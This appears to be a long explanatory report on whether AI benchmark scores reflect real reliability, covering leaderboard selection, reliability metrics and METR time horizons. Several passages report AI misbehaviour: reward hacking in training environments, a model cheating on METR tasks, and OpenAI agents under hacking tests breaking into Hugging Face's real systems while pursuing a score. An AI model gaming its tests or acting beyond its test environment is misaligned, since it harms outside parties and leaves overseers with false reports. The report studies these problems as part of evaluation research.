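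One result is hard to explain as an artefact of test preparation. The researchers measured how well models predicted text that people had written in 2025, taken from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific preprints. All the models were older than the text, so none could have seen it. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The common factor, whatever it is, therefore also shows up in a task that few companies would prepare for. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models with additional training as assistants, because that training raises benchmark scores but makes the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

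The common factor is less useful for comparing today's leading models, which are similar in general ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, leads on GPQA Diamond but not on Humanity's Last Exam. Differences between the leaders' scores may come mostly from what the factor doesn't explain, and outside researchers can't check this by giving the models equal training.

A more basic limit is that the common factor doesn't measure reliability. The 24 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests that count correct answers, so a factor calculated from their scores can reflect only accuracy. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the slightly more accurate model also gave far more wrong answers. If all 24 benchmarks had that pattern, the common factor would be very strong and would rank the more error-prone model higher. The evidence for broad gains therefore shows that models got better at many kinds of question,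 but not whether they also became more consistent or better at recognising what they don't know.

### Safety tests that track capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with scores for general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models, and found that many of the safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. If the correlation is 0.9, for instance, general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score. A company could then train a larger model, do no safety work, and report progress on safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and proposes that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

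A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes of some kind, a good test of those mistakes should show that correlation, and pursuing higher scores would improve this part of safety too. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, since scores assigned by coin toss wouldn't correlate with capability. Before treating a score that is separable from capability as a measure of safety, researchers would also need to show that it is repeatable and that it predicts harm outside the test.

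Some aspects of reliability seem to vary separately from general ability. For instance, three models that scored almost the same on a general index had widely different reported hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. A company that raises its models' general capability may therefore also improve some kinds of safety, but it can't count on lowering their hallucination rates.

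## Developers' records and testimony: what they report, submit and train for

According to the claim about selection, evaluation culture discourages companies from working directly on reducing hallucination. For that to be true, the field has to reward people for high scores, companies have to respond by choosing models and training tasks that raise those scores, and whatever the scores leave out has to get less attention as a result. Papers, leaderboard entries and launch announcements provide evidence on the first two conditions. The third is much harder to document because developers don't publish the work they skipped.

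### What influential papers praise

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what researchers present as good about their own work. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting every quality presented as desirable. In total, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. They also recorded whether each paper mentioned a need in society or any possible harm.

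| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Praises performance | 96% |
| Praises generalisation | 89% |
| Praises building on past work | 88% |
| Praises quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Praises efficiency | 84% |
| Praises novelty | 77% |
| Mentions a need in society | 32% |
| Mentions possible negative effects | 2% |

Researchers praise generalisation, meaning a model's ability to work on data beyond its training examples, in nearly as many papers as they praise performance. Generalisation is close to the robustness that forms part of reliability, so the list is less one-sided than critics of benchmarks might expect. But researchers can praise generalisation and still measure it only by accuracy on a standard test set.

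The percentages are rough. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but their consistency was only moderate after correcting for chance agreement. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose highly cited papers, so the results reflect what the field admired, which may differ from what an average researcher wrote. The newest papers date from 2019, before today's chatbots. By then 55% had authors from companies, up from 24% ten years earlier, so the values in academic papers were increasingly those of company researchers too.

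### How scores became the standard

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses archives, computational analysis and interviews with researchers, policymakers and technology executives to trace how AI research came to be judged by scores. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly judged one another's work as other scientists do, through peer review and gradual agreement about which ideas had proved useful. But the field split into rival camps, its projects disappointed, and funders cut back. The American government then pushed researchers towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial uses.

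In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe an arrangement that spread through speech recognition and machine translation, in which competitors all received the same training data and submitted their methods to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could then evaluate an experiment every hour.

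Koch and Peterson credit this system with much of AI's later progress, because it showed clearly what worked and let the field absorb new people quickly. They also think it helped narrow the field to one approach, ever-larger deep learning models, to the detriment of methods that might have been easier to explain or used less energy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, quotes their explanation that if scientists can get prestigious publications only by showing record accuracy, the safest choice is to improve a proven method a little.

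This is good evidence that scores shaped careers and research agendas. It is weaker evidence that scores caused the narrowing because, as Koch and Peterson stress, deep learning also benefited from large datasets and faster computers. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes benchmarks and large models as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large models were best at, and those models were so opaque that they became harder to judge in any other way.

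A field can rely almost entirely on one method and still produce systems that do many things. The experiments with new test pictures and with equal training found that better models tended to do better on many tests.

Results on a shared benchmark can also overturn a widely held opinion. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), where several researchers answer the same questions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was once stigmatised. He thinks it took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark that everyone understood, to change people's minds. If he is right, the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe began when an unfashionable approach won an open contest. Kyunghyun Cho, another contributor, partly blames poor evaluation on researchers trying to publish as many papers as possible, which would be a problem under any scoring method.

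Without a shared test, outsiders often can't check claims of progress. Raji and colleagues give the example of face recognition. Before an American government programme called FERET began in 1993, researchers had published results on a common set of images for only a few algorithms, so nobody could make an informed comparison. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* credits benchmarks with the deep learning revolution, even though researchers broke the statisticians' rule that test sets should stay locked away. Such successes support using benchmarks to compare methods, but they don't show that the field compared the right things.

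### What a score leaves out

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but object when people treat a small collection of tasks as a measure of general ability. They use GLUE, the set of English-language tasks, to show how haphazard such collections can be. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and then removed tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The last criterion is sensible for a benchmark, but it selects tasks by how poorly the models of 2018 performed on them, which may have little to do with what understanding a language requires.

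A benchmark can also redirect a field's effort. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching long sequences of moves, and Raji and colleagues cite historical work which found that other problems and methods suffered. Sometimes the redirection is deliberate, as when the American government spent more than $6.5 million on FERET because its defence department wanted better face recognition. A benchmark for "general" ability also steers research, but without a particular use in mind, researchers can't check whether the steering worked.

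An average score can also hide how accurate a system needs to be for each task. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy may be enough for identifying iris species, but judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might require at least 99%. A leaderboard that averages the two tasks gives equal credit for a point gained on either. Raji and colleagues' position paper relies on selected cases, so it can show that these problems occur but not how often.

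The tendency to neglect other measures when one is rewarded is better documented outside AI. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations so that staff could work in the emergency room. Others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been.

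The ambulances are an example of gaming, but the cancelled operations are closer to the worry about AI, because they shifted real effort from work outside the target to work that counted towards it. The parallel is limited because hospital managers faced strong pressure from a single authority, whereas an AI company also has customers who can complain or leave.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures together, along with qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected. They mention a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including work quality and client service. Using several measures helps only if they cover different things.

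### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Companies have long used benchmark scores to sell their products. Raji and colleagues report that Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing, and that in 2021 Microsoft described a model's result on SuperGLUE as a milestone towards general AI. More recently, companies have competed for the top rank on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena, and now Arena). Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn these votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes, excluding ties.

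Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies entered many unreleased models under false names, saw the results privately and could then choose which one to release. In a three-month period shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and Google had ten. They found none from academic laboratories.

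How much a company can gain this way depends on whether the variants differ in quality or only in luck. Suppose a company enters 27 variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 20. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean. The expected results are:

| Spread of true quality among the variants | Best score, above the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
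|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical) | 20 points | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 points | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 points | 36 | 9 |

If all the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck. The more they differ, the larger the total gain and the more of it is real. If the company releases the winner and visitors keep voting, the part of the gain due to luck shrinks. With three times as many votes before the company chose, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √3, and the 20 points in the first row would become about 12.

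Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A simulation of bigger batches gave larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20 variants.

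### The organisers' reply

Arena replied that the effect was much smaller. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which fits the arithmetic for identical variants. It also correctly pointed out that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped. Luck could easily explain the 17-point gap between them. But Singh and colleagues used the copies to show that luck alone could move a model up several places, and it evidently can on a crowded leaderboard.

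The inconsistent figures in the paper may be left over from a correction. Arena complained that the original simulation simply drew random numbers, with a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The published paper describes a different method, which simulates individual votes and gives the lower estimate.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical comment on the paper, distinguishes real differences between variants from luck and objects that helping a developer pick the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is right if the variant that wins votes is better in general. But if voters like flattery or long answers, selection will favour those too, and fresh votes won't correct the score because new visitors have the same tastes.

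Singh and colleagues have some evidence that models can acquire skills specific to the leaderboard. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests like those on the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but one would expect this pattern from training on the test task. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

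Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Arena depends on people trusting its rankings, and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They acknowledge that they began the study because one of their own models seemed to be getting too few contests. They call private testing an undisclosed policy for a few favoured companies. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any company can submit variants, and that Cohere tested nine models before release in early 2025.

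By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* allowed every provider to test several unreleased variants and treated a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The new votes help correct for lucky scores but not for tuning to voters' preferences, and the company still shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. It also reports the results of unreleased models only to their developers, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had complained that an early reply from the organisers did not address this point. He argued that if companies can hide their failed entries, they have every reason to enter more, and the public loses a useful sign of how well those companies are doing.

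### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta credited the model Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable standard version was a different model. It ranked 32nd when it appeared on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned against reading too much into that rank, because the gaps between models were often marginal and some older models placed above widely used ones.

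In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, the benchmark's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 model. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta explained that it experiments with all kinds of versions.

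Yann LeCun later described the problem as wider than one leaderboard. As he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company, he told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. Because LeCun was leaving and was critical of Meta in general, he had less reason than before to protect its reputation. But he was in a position to know, and his account fits what was already public about the two versions of Maverick.

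Insiders can establish facts like this, which a company would not announce. They are less useful for showing what a company would have built without benchmark scores, since they too can only guess. LeCun's remark is also about how Meta reported its results. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for a leaderboard but gave customers another version, so the tuning distorted the comparison more clearly than it distorted the product. Showing that scores shape the models people use would require knowing how companies train the models they release.

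### What companies train on

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning in environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that scores each attempt. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people from companies that build environments, newer AI laboratories and leading ones. They described a growing market that is mostly closed to outsiders. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and there is now strong growth in office tasks such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and navigating Salesforce, a program for managing customer records.

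An environment has much the same parts as a benchmark: tasks, a harness and a scoring rule. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an investor's article about the start-up Prime Intellect, notes that the same environment can be used for evaluation or training. A company that wants a better score on a coding benchmark could therefore build or buy environments that closely resemble it. In one documented case of such preparation, OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public practice tasks.

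A resemblance between training tasks and a benchmark is poor evidence alone of a company's motives, because benchmarks and reinforcement learning both favour tasks that a program can score. Stronger evidence would be an order for training tasks that names the benchmark on which they should raise scores, or a gain that appears only in a benchmark's own format. The equal-training experiments found a format-specific gain on multiple-choice questions, but the models were base models, mostly small by current standards.

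The growth in office tasks suggests that customers also influence training. A spreadsheet environment may help a developer sell to businesses even if no famous benchmark includes spreadsheets. In the multitask model, these sales are the reward for work that benchmark scores don't capture, although the AI still learns only what the environment's own scoring rule checks.

That rule can leave out a great deal. Suppose the task in a training environment is to correct a customer's address, and the scoring program checks only the address field. A model that corrects the address but accidentally deletes the customer's payment history still earns full marks. Training would not discourage the deletion, and might encourage it if deleting records made the task quicker. SWE-bench has a similar fault when its tests pass a bad patch, but the fault is worse in training because it can change how the model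 behaves.

Epoch AI reports that reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without properly doing the task, was a top concern among the people it interviewed. Companies have their own reasons to fix this, because a model that learns to cheat wastes expensive computing power and disappoints customers. The work that improves training may therefore also make models more reliable, at least for errors that someone notices. The interviews can't show how much of that work companies do, and the 18 interviewees, some of whom sell training environments, may not represent the whole industry.

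### What companies publish about safety

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but they report less on what it calls responsible AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and factuality. According to AI News, most entries in the survey's table of responsible AI benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful help.

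A developer with an empty entry may still have run safety tests. OpenAI has published how often its models went beyond their authorised targets in hacking tasks, and Anthropic has described its tests for autonomous research. In-house tests like these can be more demanding than public benchmarks, but their results don't belong in a table of shared benchmarks. Developers may also run a shared test and not publish a poor result. Stanford HAI adds that leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

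The gap still matters for competition because buyers can compare two models' coding scores but usually can't compare their safety or factuality. A company that halves its models' rate of false statements will get less credit if its rivals publish no comparable figure, so it has less reason to make the effort. Reporting habits could therefore weaken the incentive to improve reliability even if every company privately cares about it. However, the table is only a partial guide to reliability. Factuality is part of reliability, but fairness is largely separate, and a model could do well on both and still answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

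Companies sometimes stop reporting a benchmark score or accept a lower one. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after it found the test flawed, though by then the leading models had little left to gain there. Its release of gpt-5-thinking-mini is stronger evidence, because that model answered slightly fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than its predecessor but gave far fewer wrong answers.

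## Repeated trials: whether reliability has risen with benchmark scores

Benchmarks for agents usually report accuracy from a single run, which hides the difference between a consistent agent and an erratic one. Repeated runs would distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has a 50% chance on every task, though both average 50%. Over eight runs, the first agent would succeed every time on 50% of the tasks, and the second on about 0.4% (0.5⁸).

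### Success in every run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of this called pass^k, which is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If n attempts at a task produce c successes, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The result is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

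The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks where tests can pick out a working solution, but a customer-service agent can't issue a refund eight times and keep the best result. In *τ-bench*, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's rules. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of them. That second figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, so GPT-4o fell between the two agents in the example.

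An agent with an average close to 100% must be fairly consistent, because pass^k can't be lower than 1 − k(1 − a), where a is the average. An agent that averages 99% over eight runs must succeed in all eight on at least 92% of the tasks, while an average of 80% doesn't guarantee that it succeeds in all eight on any task. High scores on a sound benchmark therefore mean that an agent is consistent on that benchmark's tasks, though it may still fail if a customer words the request differently.

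### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of whether reliability has kept up with accuracy is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

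Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they had a language model check its actions for broken rules. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Result |
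|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | Low in every model, with little improvement |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | Much higher than for order |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take the same steps in the same order | Lower than for types |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same | Costs varied widely, especially on GAIA |
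| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | Near the ceiling for most models |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats and names change | Near the ceiling for most models |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | Very uneven, with modest gains in the latest models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better in recent models |
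| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right | Better on *τ-bench*; flat or worse on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Better on *τ-bench*; little change on GAIA |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Markedly better in recent models |
| Safety | Harm | How serious the violations are | Mostly low to moderate severity |

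Three of the formulas show how the metrics work:

- Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. A task that it solves in three of the five scores 0.04.
- Prompt robustness is accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, with a maximum of 1.
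- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

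The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone supervising an agent. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained their models for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm it. If so, companies have been working on parts of reliability that accuracy scores don't measure. They have a commercial reason to do this, since the paper cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Consistency has improved much less, perhaps because companies have neglected it or because it is harder to improve.

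### Whether the two trends can be compared

The overall score looks flat partly because of how it is built. It excludes safety, one of the areas that improved most, because averaging could hide rare but severe harm. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall trend look worse. Fault and environment robustness make up two ninths of the score and had little room to rise. Outcome consistency, which probably matters most to users, makes up only one ninth, the same share as consistency of cost.

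Outcome consistency can also fall while an agent improves. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%:

| Chance of success on each task | Outcome consistency | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |

A user who needs the agent to work every time benefits from both steps, but the consistency score drops sharply at the first and only returns to its starting value at the second. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure by small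 models could also be part of the explanation.

The Brier score has the opposite bias. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have raised this part of the overall score, which makes the small overall gain more surprising.

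The *τ-bench* results are also imprecise. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of up to 19 points, depending on how much the outcomes vary between runs. The paper's text reports clear gains in calibration on both benchmarks, but one caption describes every agent as severely overconfident on *τ-bench*, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. An early preprint contained a mistake in calculating outcome consistency, so quotations should come from the conference version.

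A point of accuracy and a point on this composite reliability scale have no common unit, so comparing the slopes of the two scores gives weak evidence that reliability has lagged. The finding about outcomes is stronger evidence, because even the newest models in the study often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

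Some of the inconsistency may not be the agent's fault. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes inconsistency between runs to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour. If a request has two reasonable readings and the answer key accepts only one, a good agent may pass on some runs and fail on others.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reliability specialists Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite the study and agree that average accuracy measures only capability, but they want a stricter standard. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold when the model or its tools change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that their metrics do not meet this standard. Engineers normally define reliability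 as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and nobody has yet agreed what the conditions or failures are for a general-purpose agent.

### Newer models and harder conditions

Later studies cover models that the twelve-metric study didn't include. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model 20 times on each task. A run counts as a success only if the agent leaves the company's records in exactly the right state, with no unwanted changes elsewhere.

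| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs | Share of the average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on average, well within the margin of error, but Astra is more than twice as likely to complete a task every time. Astra is eight points behind Opus 5 on average but almost level with it when all 20 runs have to succeed. A buyer who looked only at the averages would miss both facts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but could rarely be relied on to solve them.

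Agents most often failed because they didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. This category made up 80% of failures on average and 97% for Astra. These figures don't necessarily contradict the near-perfect fault robustness in the earlier study, because they are shares of failures rather than failure rates, and the category covers much more than broken tools. The faults that Rabanser and colleagues introduced may also have been easy to handle, and they acknowledge that their tests covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice.

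A larger robustness study, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), supports that suspicion. It compares agents on matching versions of the same tasks, with and without added hazards. With the hazards added, the five strongest of its 16 models fell 46.7 points, from 92.9% to 46.3%, while the five weakest fell 24.5 points. The strongest models had further to fall, so this doesn't show that they are more fragile. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth place to first.

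Most of this loss came from tasks that models could no longer solve in any attempt, rather than tasks they solved only sometimes. This was true of all 13 models that ran four times. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 93% of the ordinary versions on a single attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when its best of four attempts counted. Repeating a clean benchmark eight times would not have revealed this problem, which the paper calls a loss of capability and Rabanser and colleagues would call a lack of robustness.

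These studies don't trace several years of releases, so they can't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has been growing or shrinking.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons provide a longer history. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

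p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the two have grown at very similar rates. Witkin criticises the measure in *Against the METR graph* but accepts that the rates of improvement are alike. In the formula, h has grown while β has stayed about the same.

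If a model's horizons are 10 hours at 50% success and 2 hours at 80%, and both double, its success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 80% to 88%, so it fails about two fifths less often. This counts against the claim that developers have neglected reliability altogether. If models had only become able to do longer tasks occasionally, while failing as often as before on shorter ones, the 80% horizon would not double.

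On the same curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours would have a 99% horizon of just under three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

An 80% horizon is also an average over tasks of a given length, so it doesn't show whether a model can repeat a success. In METR's tests, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all eight runs on about 33% of the tasks in this range, which is between the rates for the two agents at the start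 of this section.

METR's tasks are self-contained with clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

### The limits of the task suite

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. On the new suite, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old one. The choice of tasks therefore affects how fast the horizon appears to grow, as well as how long it appears to be.

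Few of the tasks were still too hard for the latest models, and the suite soon approached saturation. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch near the top. A time horizon has no maximum, but its margin of error grows when models rarely fail long tasks, because METR needs those failures to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

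Cheating makes the estimates more uncertain still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses an approach that the task forbids. The horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
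|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. For a customer, though, 11.3 hours is probably the most useful figure, because a task that a model has only appeared to complete still needs doing. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

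A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August report on the incident concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how the test scored them. The incident shows that an agent's pursuit of a score can do harm outside the test, but one incident can't show that competition over benchmarks causes such behaviour.

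On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press reports summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), with much longer tasks in the suite, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

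The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting designs useful.

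## Studies of AI at work: whether higher scores carry over to use

A model can score well on a benchmark and still be less useful at work than the score suggests. Such a gap has four ordinary explanations. The test may leave out something that matters on the job. The model may be able to do the work, but not reliably. People may be slow to adopt it because they need time to learn the tools and reorganise their work. Or the models studied may be outdated by the time the results come out. None of these requires anyone to have optimised for the benchmark, so a gap alone doesn't support the claim about selection.

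### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes hidden tests, but the maintainers of a real project also read the code. In METR (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged into their code and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

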